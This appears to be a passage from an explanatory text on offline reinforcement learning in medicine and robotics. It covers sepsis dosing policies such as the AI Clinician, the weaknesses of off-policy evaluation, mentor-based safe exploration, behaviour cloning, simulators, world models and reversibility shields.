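Researchers have tried these methods on sepsis more often than on any other medical problem. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each a patient needs. Before the Covid pandemic, sepsis affected about 250,000 people a year in the UK and killed 48,000 of them, according to the trial registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

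In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues learned a dosing policy from hospital records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The records came from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston and were divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 groups, which are the states, and suggests a dose of fluid and of vasopressor. Each treatment has five dose levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

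The team tested the policy on a second database of about 79,000 patients from other American hospitals. They reported that its estimated value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its suggestions. Senior author Aldo Faisal said in an announcement by Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre, that an intensive-care doctor sees about 15,000 patients in a career, while the system had processed the records of nearly 100,000.

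The table of matching records shows why that comparison makes the system look better than it should. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors gave the suggested pair of doses 70% of the time, only about 160 of 100,000 patients would match in every block. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski and Faisal, 2019) recommends asking of any such study how many patients actually help to evaluate the new policy, whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, and whether it will behave as intended on future patients.

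Patients whose treatment matches the policy are also unlikely to be typical. A patient who needs no vasopressor for three days is easy to match and usually survives. A very sick patient receives large and changing doses, which rarely match any fixed rule. Lower mortality among matching patients could therefore partly reflect milder illness, in ways the records may not show.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) also challenged the system, by examining the treatment it suggested for individual patients. A good average over thousands of patients can hide suggestions that no doctor would accept, and a doctor can often recognise these without statistics. The AI Clinician's developers responded with further details of their methods in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician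 and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

#### Later evaluations

Later work suggests that these estimates are fragile. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis data set. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation measure and with how researchers defined states, actions and rewards, so one experiment isn't enough to tell whether a ranking would hold under other choices. In some cases a random policy scored higher than the learned ones.

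Two estimators can also give different results for the same policy and the same patients. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving sepsis patients fluid with never giving it. It used two estimators, LURE and DRL, of which only LURE accounts for actions that the records do not show. The figures are based on an organ failure score, so lower is better, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

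| Policy | DRL | LURE |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8–68.8) | 62.1 (60.2–64.0) |
| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4–71.9) | 68.6 (67.0–70.2) |

DRL shows no clear difference, while LURE strongly favours giving fluid. The choice between them depends on whether important actions are missing from the records, which cannot be determined from the records themselves. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* reports a similar problem with three learned policies. Weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation gave widely varying results, and the policies' intervals overlapped.

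An evaluation can reward a dangerous error. Guidelines recommend increasing vasopressors when blood pressure stays low, but doctors also withdraw them when a dying patient moves to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the usual records have no label for this change of goal. A policy can therefore learn to withdraw the drugs from very sick patients in general. Evaluations commonly measure how closely a policy's doses match those of doctors, and this error improves that score. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that current models cannot distinguish sepsis that doctors could reverse from sepsis that is part of dying.

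### Vasopressin in septic shock

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the most prominent recent study, used records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn when to add it. Every hour, for up to five days, the resulting policy is either to start vasopressin or to wait. A policy with one yes-or-no choice can match the recorded treatment far more often than one that chooses among 25 combinations of doses.

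The rule was then evaluated on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Under it, 87% of them would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who actually did, and treatment would usually have started earlier. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's reward to be 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, patients had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital when their treatment agreed with the rule.

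Kalimouttou and colleagues checked these results unusually thoroughly. They tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. No treatment rule could plausibly affect that, so an association would have suggested a fault in the analysis. They found no association. They also calculated that a hidden variable would have to be linked to both the treatment and death by a factor of about 1.46 to explain the whole result. That is not a very strong link, and the records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control.

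Other checks weakened the findings. Three of them changed only the analysis, not the patients or their treatment. When the team lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the reduction in the odds of death shrank from 19% to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. The reduction also lost significance when they divided time into two-hour blocks, or gave all parts of the reward equal weight. In the 628 Californian patients held back from training, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 started it in the recommended hour.

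Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis also give some reason to doubt a large effect. They found no significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study. Those trials did not test this rule, so they do not refute it, and one found signs of a benefit in less severe shock. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves say bedside use requires randomised trials.

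### What trials have found

Imperial College announced in 2018 that it would next try the AI Clinician in UK hospitals. It began with a study in "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's suggestions for patients whom other doctors were treating. Shadow mode can reveal software faults and alarming dose suggestions for current patients, but it can't show whether following the suggestions would save lives, because the patients receive whatever their own doctors choose and their outcomes therefore reflect the old policy.

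The next study, XP2, was meant to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes it as a feasibility study with a planned 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. The registry record *AI Clinician XP2* gives June 2023 as the planned end date. As of June 2026, the record listed the study's status as unknown and had not been updated since February 2023.

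As of late 2026, no trial appears to have reported how patients fared under a sepsis policy learned by offline reinforcement learning. Eight years after the AI Clinician appeared, the evidence for the best-known medical use of the method therefore still consists mainly of estimates from old records. The lack of trial results doesn't prove that the policies are bad, since trials are slow and expensive and hospitals have good reason to hesitate.

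But such a trial is feasible. *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, is a randomised trial with 2,012 participants in which an algorithm sorts patients into groups. For patients in one group, the electronic record randomises whether the doctor sees an alert about which fluid to give. The registry does not describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning, but the same design would suit a learned policy.

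### Live tests behind offline results

Researchers who publish benchmark results can measure a policy's true return by running it in a simulator, but they often also use the simulator to choose which policy to report. A learning algorithm has many settings, such as the strength of its pessimism and the length of training, and the best values differ from task to task. A researcher can train a policy with each combination of settings, run all the policies in the simulator, and publish the best score. That score then depends on live tests, even though each policy was trained only on fixed records.

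Jackson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work often chose among policies by testing them extensively in the environment, without documenting it. Such testing harms nobody in a simulator, but the results overstate what a hospital could achieve, because the hospital would have to try the rejected policies on patients.

Suppose an algorithm run with different settings produces policies whose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Someone who must pick one without a test gets 50 on average. Testing k policies live and keeping the best gives an expected score of 100 × k/(k + 1), which is 80 for four policies and 95 for nineteen. A paper could therefore report 95 while a hospital that can't run live tests gets 50 on average, even with the same algorithm and equally good data.

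*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) proposes that researchers report the expected best score for each number of live tests, so that readers can look up the score for the number they can run. The ranking of the algorithms depended on this number in the paper's experiments on robotics, finance and energy management. With only a few tests, behavioural cloning often did better than offline reinforcement learning. Cloning is a cautious choice for someone who can't test at all, provided the recorded behaviour is good enough to copy.

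Developers can also choose settings from the records alone, as in the comparison of tuned offline learning with cloning. The AI Clinician's team trained 500 candidate models and kept the one with the highest estimated lower bound. The highest of 500 noisy estimates is likely to be high partly by luck, like the best of the 20 rare treatments in the hospital example. Testing on a second database, as the team did, can reveal this. It helps less with a bias that both databases share, such as the missing labels for comfort care.

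### The first deployment is an experiment

Off-policy evaluation works well for rejecting policies before they reach a patient, either because their estimates are poor or because their suggestions alarm experienced doctors. But a favourable estimate depends on assumptions about hidden factors, the probabilities of the doctors' choices or the quality of a model, and further analysis of the same data cannot confirm these assumptions. Deploying the policy for the first time is therefore still exploration.

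Testing a fixed policy in a trial is a much better kind of exploration than online learning from scratch, because the policy can go through the same review as any other trial treatment. If a favourable estimate of the policy's performance convinces some experts but not others, it may also create the clinical equipoise that Freedman required of a trial.

A direct comparison also gives far more information per patient. To detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, a conventional randomised trial needs roughly 1,500 patients in each group. Suppose instead that we rely on past records, that treatment involves twenty decisions, and that the new policy has a 50% chance of agreeing with the past doctor at each one. Finding 1,500 past patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout would then take about 1.6 billion records. Random assignment also removes hidden confounding, which adding more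 records cannot do.

In such a trial, doctors decide how to respond to the policy's advice, so the treatment patients receive may not follow the policy that the developers evaluated. The hospital should therefore compare doctors who see the advice with doctors who do not, and record when doctors overrule it. It also needs a rule for stopping early and a way to return to ordinary care at once. Because the first patients face the greatest uncertainty, the hospital should start with a few, under close supervision, before extending the policy to more.

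## Mentors, simulators and limited live trials

Doctors who can overrule a policy during a trial know things that aren't in the charts. An agent could learn from them instead of from offline data, or from both. It could also learn in a simulator, or practise in the real world under restrictions that keep its errors small. If one of these options always worked, there would be little reason to accept the limits of offline data.

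### Asking a mentor

In Heaven or Hell, a mentor who knows where each action leads can solve the problem with one answer. In larger environments, it is hard to design an agent that asks often enough to be safe but rarely enough to be useful.

#### Kosoy's advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studied an agent that can either act or delegate to an advisor at each step. When it delegates, the agent sees both the advisor's action and the result. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. Otherwise it may act badly, as long as its errors are recoverable.

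The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It draws one hypothesis according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while before drawing again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

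Suppose a robot reaches a slope that is either a useful shortcut or a fatal drop. The advisor would take a shortcut at least 10% of the time and would never take a fatal drop. The robot therefore hands control to the advisor whenever it would otherwise try the slope. If the advisor goes down it once, the robot knows it is safe. If the advisor goes another way 50 times in a row, the slope is probably a drop, since the chance of the advisor avoiding a shortcut that many times is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The robot has then learned to avoid the slope without anyone falling. A log of the advisor's past trips would support the same inference only if it included enough trips past this slope.

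Kosoy proved that both regret and the number of delegations grow sublinearly in H = 1/(1 − γ), the number of future steps the agent effectively cares about. Total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and delegations grow roughly as H^(1/4). When H rises from 10,000 to 100 million, regret per step under this formula falls from 10% to 1%, while delegations rise only from 10 to 100. But the regret formula omits a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, this factor is at least about 1,000, which makes the regret bound uninformative until H reaches something like a trillion steps.

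#### Mentee

After their theorem about agents that try everything, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot about the environment or the mentor by watching. Because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor in any computable environment, and it may do better.

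Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee explores safely, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and fall into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address this with a form of pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also considers it possible to receive a very low reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its best plan is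 worth −1 or less. For example, if L is 100 and even the best plan carries a 2% risk of receiving −100 forever, that plan is worth at most 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the mentor takes over.

When acting for itself, the agent provably never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has caused it before. Its performance approaches that of its best mentor, because mentors take over at random times to show it what they would do. These sessions become rarer but also longer. With γ = 0.99, I calculate from the paper's schedule that mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about 4% around the trillionth. Practical versions would need a much less demanding schedule.

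#### When the agent can stop asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure safety as the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. They first show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as T grows is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

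The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000. If each wrong guess carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

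An agent can act safely if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough, in a formal sense, to learn from examples. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices, and it acts on a prediction only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

This relies on *local generalisation*, the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For a situation x and an earlier situation x′, let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in x, and let m(x) be the mentor's choice. Then

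|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number, unrelated to the low reward above. In their later work, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, using the advice for one spot on the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and the agent may use the wrong advice with confidence.

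Sublinear regret is a weak safety guarantee. If a car company's crashes grow as the square root of its mileage, its crash rate approaches zero, but its total number of crashes keeps rising. The 2024 paper therefore requires that the total extra probability of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, approach zero as T grows.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with traps and infinitely many states. Kosoy's proof covers only finitely many states. In the 2025 result, regret compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor, so an agent that gets trapped while its mentor reaches a state of lasting high reward misses nearly all the reward its mentor earns. Over T time steps, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a state. The table leaves out constant factors.

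| Features per state | Questions per step over a million steps | Steps before this falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 18% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A patient's chart has far more than ten features. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear with that many features, and suggest that an initial set of offline data could improve them a lot, because the agent would no longer have to learn about every kind of situation by asking the mentor.

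#### Unsafe or absent mentors

All these guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. In an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) conceded that her conditions are unrealistic for humans, since the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. Small violations can matter a great deal, because her agent tests only whether the advisor might ever take an action. If a surgeon makes a certain fatal slip once in a billion operations, that action passes the test, which does not stop the agent from repeating it in every operation.

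One reply is that the mentor only has to be better than the alternatives. Plaut and colleagues guarantee safety relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a fairly safe doctor will be nearly as safe as that doctor. They add in the 2024 paper that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application at all. Ebtekar and Cohen also require less of a mentor than a system that relies on people to block bad actions, because their mentor needs to know one safe action but does not have to recognise every dangerous one. Kosoy also developed a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone, according to *New paper* (2019), a summary by MIRI, the research institute she worked with.

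The mentor must also be available. Liaw and Plaut note that a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical, and that an agent may have to act safely before help arrives. If each of 10,000 robots asks for help once an hour and each question takes three minutes, 500 people must be on duty at all times. This number should fall as the robots learn. Trusted AI systems could also act as mentors, but someone must first establish that they are safe. Neither solution helps a self-driving car that meets fallen timber at high speed, because it must brake or swerve before a person could understand the question.

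### Copying once or asking again

Copying an expert's recorded actions and asking the expert for help both teach the agent what the expert would do, but a cloned policy has nothing to copy in situations the expert never encountered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp.

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake in 1% of the situations that the expert would meet, and a task takes 100 steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy into unfamiliar territory, where every later action is also wrong. The classic bound on the expected number of mistakes is εT², for an error rate ε and T steps:

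0.01 × 100² = 100

which means a mistake at every step. The bound is loose in this example. The policy has left the expert's path by step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding these up over 100 steps gives about 37 mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger that avoids this growth. The learner trains on the demonstrations and then performs the task itself. The expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, the learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The learner now practises on the situations that its own mistakes create. If it reaches an error rate of 1% on those, the expected number of mistakes is εT:

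0.01 × 100 = 1

DAgger's advantage is smaller where mistakes are irreversible. Making one mistake in 100 steps instead of 37 helps a lot when the robot can recover, but not if that one mistake drives it off a cliff. The expert also labels situations that the partly trained learner has already reached, so the basic method is a kind of live exploration. A mentor who chooses the action before the agent moves gives more protection.

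The quadratic bound also makes copying look worse than it often is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses cloning that maximises the probability of the recorded actions, which is the usual way to train it. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone loses a share of the possible reward that is at most about log(number of candidate policies) divided by the number of demonstrations, regardless of the task's length. With a thousand candidate policies and a thousand demonstrations, the loss is around 0.7%, leaving out a constant. The two results are compatible because the older bound takes the error rate per step as given, while the newer one shows that enough complete demonstrations make this rate very small.

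*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) considers continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces. Errors from copying can grow exponentially there, not just quadratically, and a better learning procedure cannot always prevent this. A deviation of 1 mm that grows by 10% per step exceeds 13 metres after 100 steps. The paper studies two remedies: having the policy commit to several actions at a time, and collecting more exploratory demonstrations.

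### Practising in a simulator

In a simulator, an agent can try everything and crash as often as necessary. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator because Go is fully defined by its rules. Physical systems are harder to simulate, but careful engineering can make a simulator accurate enough for training. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a racing drone in simulation and used measurements from real flights to correct the simulated physics. The real drone won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions.

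#### Errors in the simulator

Small errors can add up much as they do in cloning. Suppose the simulator gets the next state wrong 1% of the time. After t steps, the simulated run has separated from the real one with a probability of up to t%. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the estimated total over 100 steps can be wrong by about

0.01 × 100²/2 = 50

points out of 100. Training can make this worse, because it favours the policies that the simulator overrates. If the programmer modelled a staircase as a ramp, a delivery robot that practises there will learn to take the stairs, as it did when its own network overestimated their value.

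One remedy is to vary whatever the engineers are unsure about, such as friction or weight, so that the policy has to cope with a range of possible worlds. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to handle a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts, but in only 20% when the cube was as scrambled as possible. Variation helps only if the real world lies within the simulated range. Engineers know roughly how slippery plastic can be, but a hospital simulating its high dose would have to include both a world where the dose cures 90% of patients and one where it cures 20%, and practice in both would not show which is real. Kosoy doubts, for the same reason, that simulation is enough for surgery or spaceflight, since it leaves out some of the intricacies of the physical world.

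#### Simulators learned from recordings

A *world model* is a simulator that a neural network learns from data. If the data are recordings, the agent can practise by trial and error in the simulator without acting in the real environment. OpenAI's stored web pages are a simpler form of the same idea.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from about 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. Its world model learned to predict the next images on the screen from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first imitated the players and then practised inside the model, where another network predicted the rewards. It never played the real game during training.

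Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline data. The task takes more than 20,000 actions in a row, and the agent succeeded in 0.7% of its attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards diamonds, in 29%. Practising inside a world model learned from the recordings worked better than only imitating them. The model needed recorded actions for only a small part of the video, which could be valuable in driving or robotics, where there is far more video without a record of the controls than with one.

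A learned simulator still has the same gaps as its training data, and the agent may learn to rely on whatever the network generates to fill them. Dreamer 4, which learns from recordings of people playing Minecraft, limits this by keeping its policy close to the players' behaviour. Minecraft recordings also provide unusually good data about failure, because players aren't hurt when their characters fall into lava.

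World models can also do some of a mentor's work. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) presents a system that learns a world model and a reward model, and uses them to search for corrections when a policy copied from an expert goes wrong. This takes less of the expert's time than DAgger does, but the agent has to rely on the world model's prediction of what a correction will do instead of on the expert.

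### Offline first, then live

Laboratory robots often learn from both recorded data and live practice. The robot learns what it can offline, then acts under restrictions and corrects its remaining errors. QT-Opt's final round of live grasps is an early example.

#### Why pessimism can get in the way

The caution that protects an offline learner can make it perform worse at the start of live practice. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Cal-QL*. Suppose a robot has learned a good grasp worth 10, but conservative training has pushed its estimate down to 2. During live practice, the robot tries a clumsy grasp and accurately estimates its value at 5. The clumsy grasp now looks better than the good one, so the robot switches to it and performs worse until it has enough experience to correct the low estimate.

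The remedy is to stop conservative training from pushing estimates below the value of a known policy, usually the recorded one. If the recorded behaviour earned 8, the estimate for the good grasp stays at about 8 or higher, and the clumsy grasp no longer looks better. This method outperformed earlier ones on 9 of 11 tasks. Constraints that keep a policy close to the records create a different problem, because they also stop the robot from trying the new actions that live practice was meant to test.

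#### Robots that practise under supervision

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave robot arms a few demonstrations and then let them practise on real objects. A person watched and took over when an arm struggled, and the arm learned from these corrections and from its own attempts. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the arms succeeded almost every time at tasks such as assembling parts of a computer. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as arms trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times faster.

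In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported similar gains with a much larger model, π\*0.6, which controls robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. The company first trained it offline on demonstrations and other robot data, then alternated work with training, which makes this growing-batch learning. The robots worked on real tasks, people corrected some of their errors, and the company retrained the model on the enlarged data set. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

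Both projects relied on cheap errors and on a supervisor with time to react.

#### Blocking what cannot be undone

Some robots must practise without anyone to put them back at the start after a failure. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a *reversibility shield*, which scores each possible action by the robot's estimated chance of getting back to its starting area afterwards, with later returns counting for less. The shield allows only actions that score above a threshold.

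The score falls with the length of the return trip as well as its danger. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain return in 20 steps scores 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83, so a threshold of 0.9 would block a safe trip because it is long. A threshold of 0.8 would allow that trip, but would also allow an action next to the starting point with a 15% chance of trapping the robot. The shield also learns from states that an outside source has labelled as inescapable, so the robot needs some knowledge of traps before it can avoid them. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover got this knowledge from a map made from orbit.

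### Choosing between the sources

| Source | Who bears the risk | What someone must know beforehand | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed records | The people in the records, then the first users | That the records cover good behaviour and include the important causes | Better combinations of recorded actions |
| Mentor | People affected when the mentor errs or the agent fails to ask | A safe action in each unfamiliar situation, and which situations are similar | What the mentor would do, and sometimes something better |
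| Hand-built simulator | Nobody during training, then the first users | How the real system works | Any consequence of the rules in the simulator |
| World model learned from records | The same people as for fixed records | The same as for fixed records | New plans made from recorded effects |
| Limited live trials | Whoever is near the agent | Which errors are tolerable, and how to stop in time | Effects that nobody has seen, within the limits |

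Agents do not always need offline data. Mentee began with no records of its environment, and AlphaGo Zero had no human games. Records are only one source of the knowledge that an agent cannot safely gain by itself, but they are often the easiest to obtain, and they improve the others. Engineers use them to correct simulators, they can spare a mentor thousands of questions, and they give a robot enough skill to make its live practice less dangerous.

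For a robot arm behind a fence, I would start with recorded data and move to supervised live practice as soon as the arm is competent, because live practice removes the remaining errors quickly. It is better for a car to learn from a simulator and a large driving log.

The hospital's case is harder because its doctors, though good mentors for ordinary cases, don't know whether the high dose works either. A simulator would contain only their guesses, and a world model trained on the file would have only four patients to learn from. These sources are all limited to what someone already knows and what follows from it. If nobody knows what the high dose does, the hospital can find out only by giving it to more patients, though it can still choose how carefully to do so.
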